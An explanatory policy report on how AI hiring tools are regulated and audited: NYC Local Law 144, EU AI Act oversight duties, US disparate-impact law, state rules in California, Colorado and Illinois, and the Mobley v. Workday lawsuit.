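Local Law 144 covers software whose scores or recommendations "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion, a definition quoted in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024). Employers can use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. They must also notify applicants and publish a summary of the audit, including its data sources and impact ratios by race and sex. Fines start at $500, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026).

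The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law. An applicant might still cite the figure when suing under a different law.

Few employers have published bias audits. Research by Groves and colleagues, cited in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), found only nineteen in the law's first six months. Research cited by Sharma and Molamohammadi found that 5% of employers had posted one.

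One reason is that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The city's rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrules other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters weigh the score alongside the résumé can decide that it doesn't need an audit. Human oversight can therefore exempt a tool from auditing, even if the recruiters nearly always follow its recommendations.

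Enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law has also been weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city agency had found one.

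The agency had particular trouble spotting violations when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), though these are the employers it most needs to find. The agency has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, so compliance may improve.

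Published audits probably give too favourable a picture, because an employer with a poor ratio has good reason to risk a small fine rather than publish evidence that could be used in a lawsuit.

### What a published ratio can miss

The city's rules let an auditor combine data from several employers that use the same tool. This helps when one employer has too few applicants for a reliable test, but it can hide adverse impact at a single employer.

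Suppose ten employers share a tool and receive equal numbers of applications from each group. The tool passes 50% of White applicants everywhere. It passes 48% of Black applicants at nine employers but only 25% at the tenth. The combined impact ratio is 0.91, and all ten employers could publish that figure, even though the tenth employer's own ratio is 0.50.

Combining different jobs causes the same problem, as Bommasani and colleagues found at pymetrics. A better audit would report results separately for each position with enough applicants and combine only those with too few.

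Another weakness is that, for tools that give scores, the law compares only the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this can't reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. Suppose 100 White and 100 Black people apply, and 50 from each group score above the median. The published ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 are White and 5 are Black, the ratio of Black to White interview rates is 0.33.

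The audit rules also don't specify whether auditors should test the tool alone or the whole decision process (*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, 2024). Testing the tool alone would have missed the managers' rejections at the Swedish food retailer.

Auditors also need data on race, which many applicants don't report. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list data requirements and data reliability among the law's unsolved problems. Their company, Eticas.ai, sells auditing software, so it would benefit from more thorough audits, but the missing race data at pymetrics show that the problem is real.

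A city could fix these faults by requiring results for each position, testing the cut-off that employers actually use and following applicants through to the final hire. Someone would still have to act on the results, and the gaps at pymetrics appeared even though the company tried to prevent them.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Article 14 requires vendors to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a hiring tool must be able to:

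- understand what the tool can and can't do
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the tool
- stop the system

Employers have a related duty to give this job to people with the necessary training, competence and authority.

These rules don't yet apply to hiring. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved their start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. One reason was a delay in writing harmonised standards, the technical documents that set out how companies can comply. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had appeared.

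The delay didn't change what the oversight duties require, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. It also didn't postpone the requirement to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, which took effect in August 2026. Applicants in the EU should therefore already be told when an interviewer is an AI, but employers don't yet have to meet the Act's standards for overseeing it.

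Article 14 of the EU AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias, and the experiments support the concern. But it requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of the bias, and the Act doesn't set a rate at which they must catch errors. Awareness may not be enough. In *Check the box!*, a warning about errors led people to check more without choosing better applicants.

### Protection or cover?

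The case for required oversight is that a person can notice things the tool has missed, such as a good reason for an employment gap, and has the authority to act on them, so someone the tool wrongly rejects still has a chance. Working recruiters can also reduce a tool's bias, as they did for gender on the Danish job portal.

The argument against requiring human oversight is that a reviewer can make a flawed tool look safe without making it safer. If regulators or employers assume that people will catch errors, there is less pressure to fix the tool. Reviewers may also get the blame for a bias that is almost impossible to see in individual applications. In the US experiment by Wilson and colleagues, people followed most of a severely biased AI's recommendations.

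Both arguments can be right, because "a person reviews the output" can mean very different amounts of work. If a recruiter receives 400 applications and opens the top 40, reading the other 360 at 20 seconds each, about the pace of Dell'Acqua's recruiters without AI, would take two hours. At five minutes each, it would take 30 hours and use up most of the time the tool saved.

Checking a random sample of rejections would take less work. If the tool had wrongly rejected 18 of the 360, a reviewer who read 40 of them carefully would have almost a 90% chance of seeing at least one mistake. On average, though, the sample would contain only two mistakes. The reviewer could reverse those two rejections, but they would be far too few to show whether the tool wrongly rejected Black applicants more often, which would take an audit to determine.

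Oversight is therefore most likely to help when employers measure its results. They could compare each group's selection rate before and after the reviewers' changes, and give reviewers time to read applications near the cut-off. If a law only requires a reviewer to be present, an employer can comply even when the reviewer approves every recommendation without reading the applications.

### Federal law on unintended discrimination

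US law offers another remedy. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, an employer can be liable for a practice that disproportionately excludes a racial group, even if nobody intended it. Lawyers call this disparate impact. Such a case has traditionally had three steps:

1. Applicants show that a specific practice caused a significant statistical gap.
2. The employer shows that the practice serves a legitimate business purpose.
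3. Applicants can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

For example, if a tool rejects anyone with a gap in employment and passes Black applicants at a lower rate, the employer might have to show why unbroken employment matters for the job. Applicants could then argue that a short skills test would work just as well and exclude fewer Black people.

The federal government is now trying to narrow this law. In April 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional. The office argued that the guidelines pressure employers to make decisions based on race (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate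 impact rules unconstitutional*).

Under the opinion's reading, an employer would only have to show that a practice was rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose. Applicants would have to prove that the practice, rather than outside factors, caused the gap. The employer in the example could probably keep its rule by saying that unbroken employment suggests reliability.

The argument about pressure has some force, because an employer worried about its ratios might set a lower cut-off for one racial group, which would treat applicants differently because of race. But the employer could also drop a requirement that doesn't predict good work, which involves no racial preference. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the commission, defends the traditional law along these lines. She argues that the law is right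 to judge any screening device by whether it measures what the job requires.

As of December 2026, applicants can still bring disparate-impact cases, because an executive order can't repeal a statute and the Justice Department's opinion doesn't bind the courts. But they can expect much less help from the federal government. The commission has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines, probably the ones that contain the four-fifths rule, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. If the guidelines were withdrawn, New York's audits would still report impact ratios, but employers would lose the usual threshold for judging those ratios.

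### California, Colorado and Illinois

States have moved in the other direction. The table compares the main rules, including those in New York City and the EU.

| Rule | Start date for hiring | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | July 2023 | Yearly audit, published impact ratios, notice to applicants |
| Illinois, HB 3773 | January 2026 | No AI use with a discriminatory effect, notice |
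| California, privacy rules | January 2027 | Notice, access to information, sometimes an opt-out or appeal |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | January 2027 | Notice, explanation after a rejection, correction of wrong data, human review |
| EU AI Act | December 2027 | Risk management, data governance, human oversight |

Illinois comes closest to regulating outcomes directly. An amendment to its Human Rights Act, which AI Law Tracker lists as in effect since 1 January 2026, bans employers from using AI in a way that has a discriminatory effect and from using postcodes as a stand-in for race or another protected characteristic.

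California's regulators also say that existing discrimination law fully covers automated hiring, according to PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026). The new privacy rules are narrower and apply only when software makes a significant decision without human involvement (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision.

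That test is stricter than having someone approve the tool's choices. The recruiter who reads 40 of 400 applications is probably involved in decisions about those 40, but it is hard to see how the recruiter analysed the other 360. However, an employer doesn't have to offer an opt-out or appeal if it uses the tool only to assess whether applicants can do the job, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. Many hiring tools could meet these conditions, although employers would presumably need evidence that theirs does.

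Colorado's law covers more tools because it applies when software materially influences a decision, even if a person makes it. A rejected applicant must get a plain explanation of the tool's role and can ask how to correct factual errors in the data. This could help someone whose résumé a parser misread, but it would do less for someone with an unfairly low score, because the right to correction excludes scores and predictions.

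Colorado repealed its earlier AI Act before the law took effect and replaced it in May 2026, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). It is less certain how strictly the state will enforce the replacement. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that enforcement is on hold because the AI company xAI sued over the earlier law. Zweifel-Keegan, writing six weeks later, still gives 1 January 2027 as the compliance date.

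### Can the vendor be liable?

Most discrimination law targets employers, but a vendor can influence hiring at thousands of them. *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in San Francisco, tests whether applicants can sue the vendor. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and was rejected every time. Some rejections allegedly came within hours (Dayton's BIN 1340, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026).

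Judge Rita Lin let the lawsuit against Workday proceed in 2024, reasoning that the company could be liable as an agent of the employers that use its software. She allowed the disparate-impact claims but rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate. In June 2026, she ruled that California's discrimination law could also protect applicants in other states, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that she dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

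No court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. Workday says they look only at job qualifications and that its customers make the hiring decisions. In November 2026, it asked Judge Lin to stop applicants from suing as a group on the main claims, and to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim. She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

Workday argues that the people suing it applied to 112 employers that used one of the disputed AI features and nearly 500 that didn't, and reported rejection or silence from both groups. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises this and the company's other arguments.

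This is weak evidence that the AI made no difference, because most applications fail anyway. Employers made about 27 million offers through Workday in 2024 from 356 million applications, or about one offer for every 13 applications. For the same reason, a list of rejections can't show discrimination. A quick rejection may also come from a simple filter, such as a question about work permits. A better test would compare Black and White applicants' selection rates for similar jobs, with the feature on and off.

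The case also shows how human oversight can affect liability. Workday argues that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to examine Workday's role job by job. If the court agrees, applicants may have to sue many employers separately, each of which sees only its own results. Vendors are in the best position to test their tools across all their customers, and they will have a stronger reason to do so if they can be held liable.

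### Cost and conflicting rules

Employers object mainly to cost, timing and overlap. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asks for at least a year to comply after Colorado publishes its final rules. Crenshaw also says the state has produced no figures on the cost of compliance. The attorney general has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw objects that this promise isn't binding.

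Other business groups warned Colorado that its rules could conflict with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. For example, if a company hires in several places and its recruiters carefully review every score, its tool may be covered by Colorado's law but not by California's privacy rules. The company may also need an audit for New York City that neither state requires.

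The European Commission estimates that compliance will add €23,850 to €40,400 to the cost of some high-risk systems, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026). That is 2 to 4 cents per application for a tool that screens a million applications, and about €48 to €81 per application for one that screens 500. The cost is a reasonable concern for small vendors and employers that build their own tools, but a poor argument for exempting the largest vendors and employers.

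Critics disagree about what to change. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the EU's demands on high-risk systems excessive and says the EU has postponed them without fixing them. In Colorado, the privacy group EPIC and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules. A shared audit standard could reduce employers' costs and make results easier to compare, but it would help applicants only if it required results for individual positions.

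### Have the rules changed hiring?

The compliance research on Local Law 144 counts published audits, and the Comptroller's review looked for violations, so neither can show whether more Black applicants got jobs. Illinois's law is less than a year old, and the California, Colorado and EU rules don't yet apply to hiring tools.

Researchers could compare hiring in New York City before and after July 2023 with hiring at similar employers elsewhere, but low compliance would make an effect hard to detect. Suppose all employers were the same size and 5% of them published an audit. If the audits raised those employers' hiring of Black applicants by 10%, the average increase across all employers would be only 0.5%. If a study found no overall change, the reason could be that audits don't work or that very few employers did them.

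The data for such a study may also become scarcer. Large US employers must report the race and sex of their workers in each broad job category on a form called the EEO-1. On 21 July 2026, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission voted to propose ending these reports (Law360, *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports*; date from Morrissette 2026, *What Isn't Measured Can Be Denied*). The reports don't cover applicants or AI use, so they can't show on their own that a tool caused a gap. But researchers could combine them with records of which employers adopted a tool or published an audit to see whether Black workers' share of management jobs changed afterwards.
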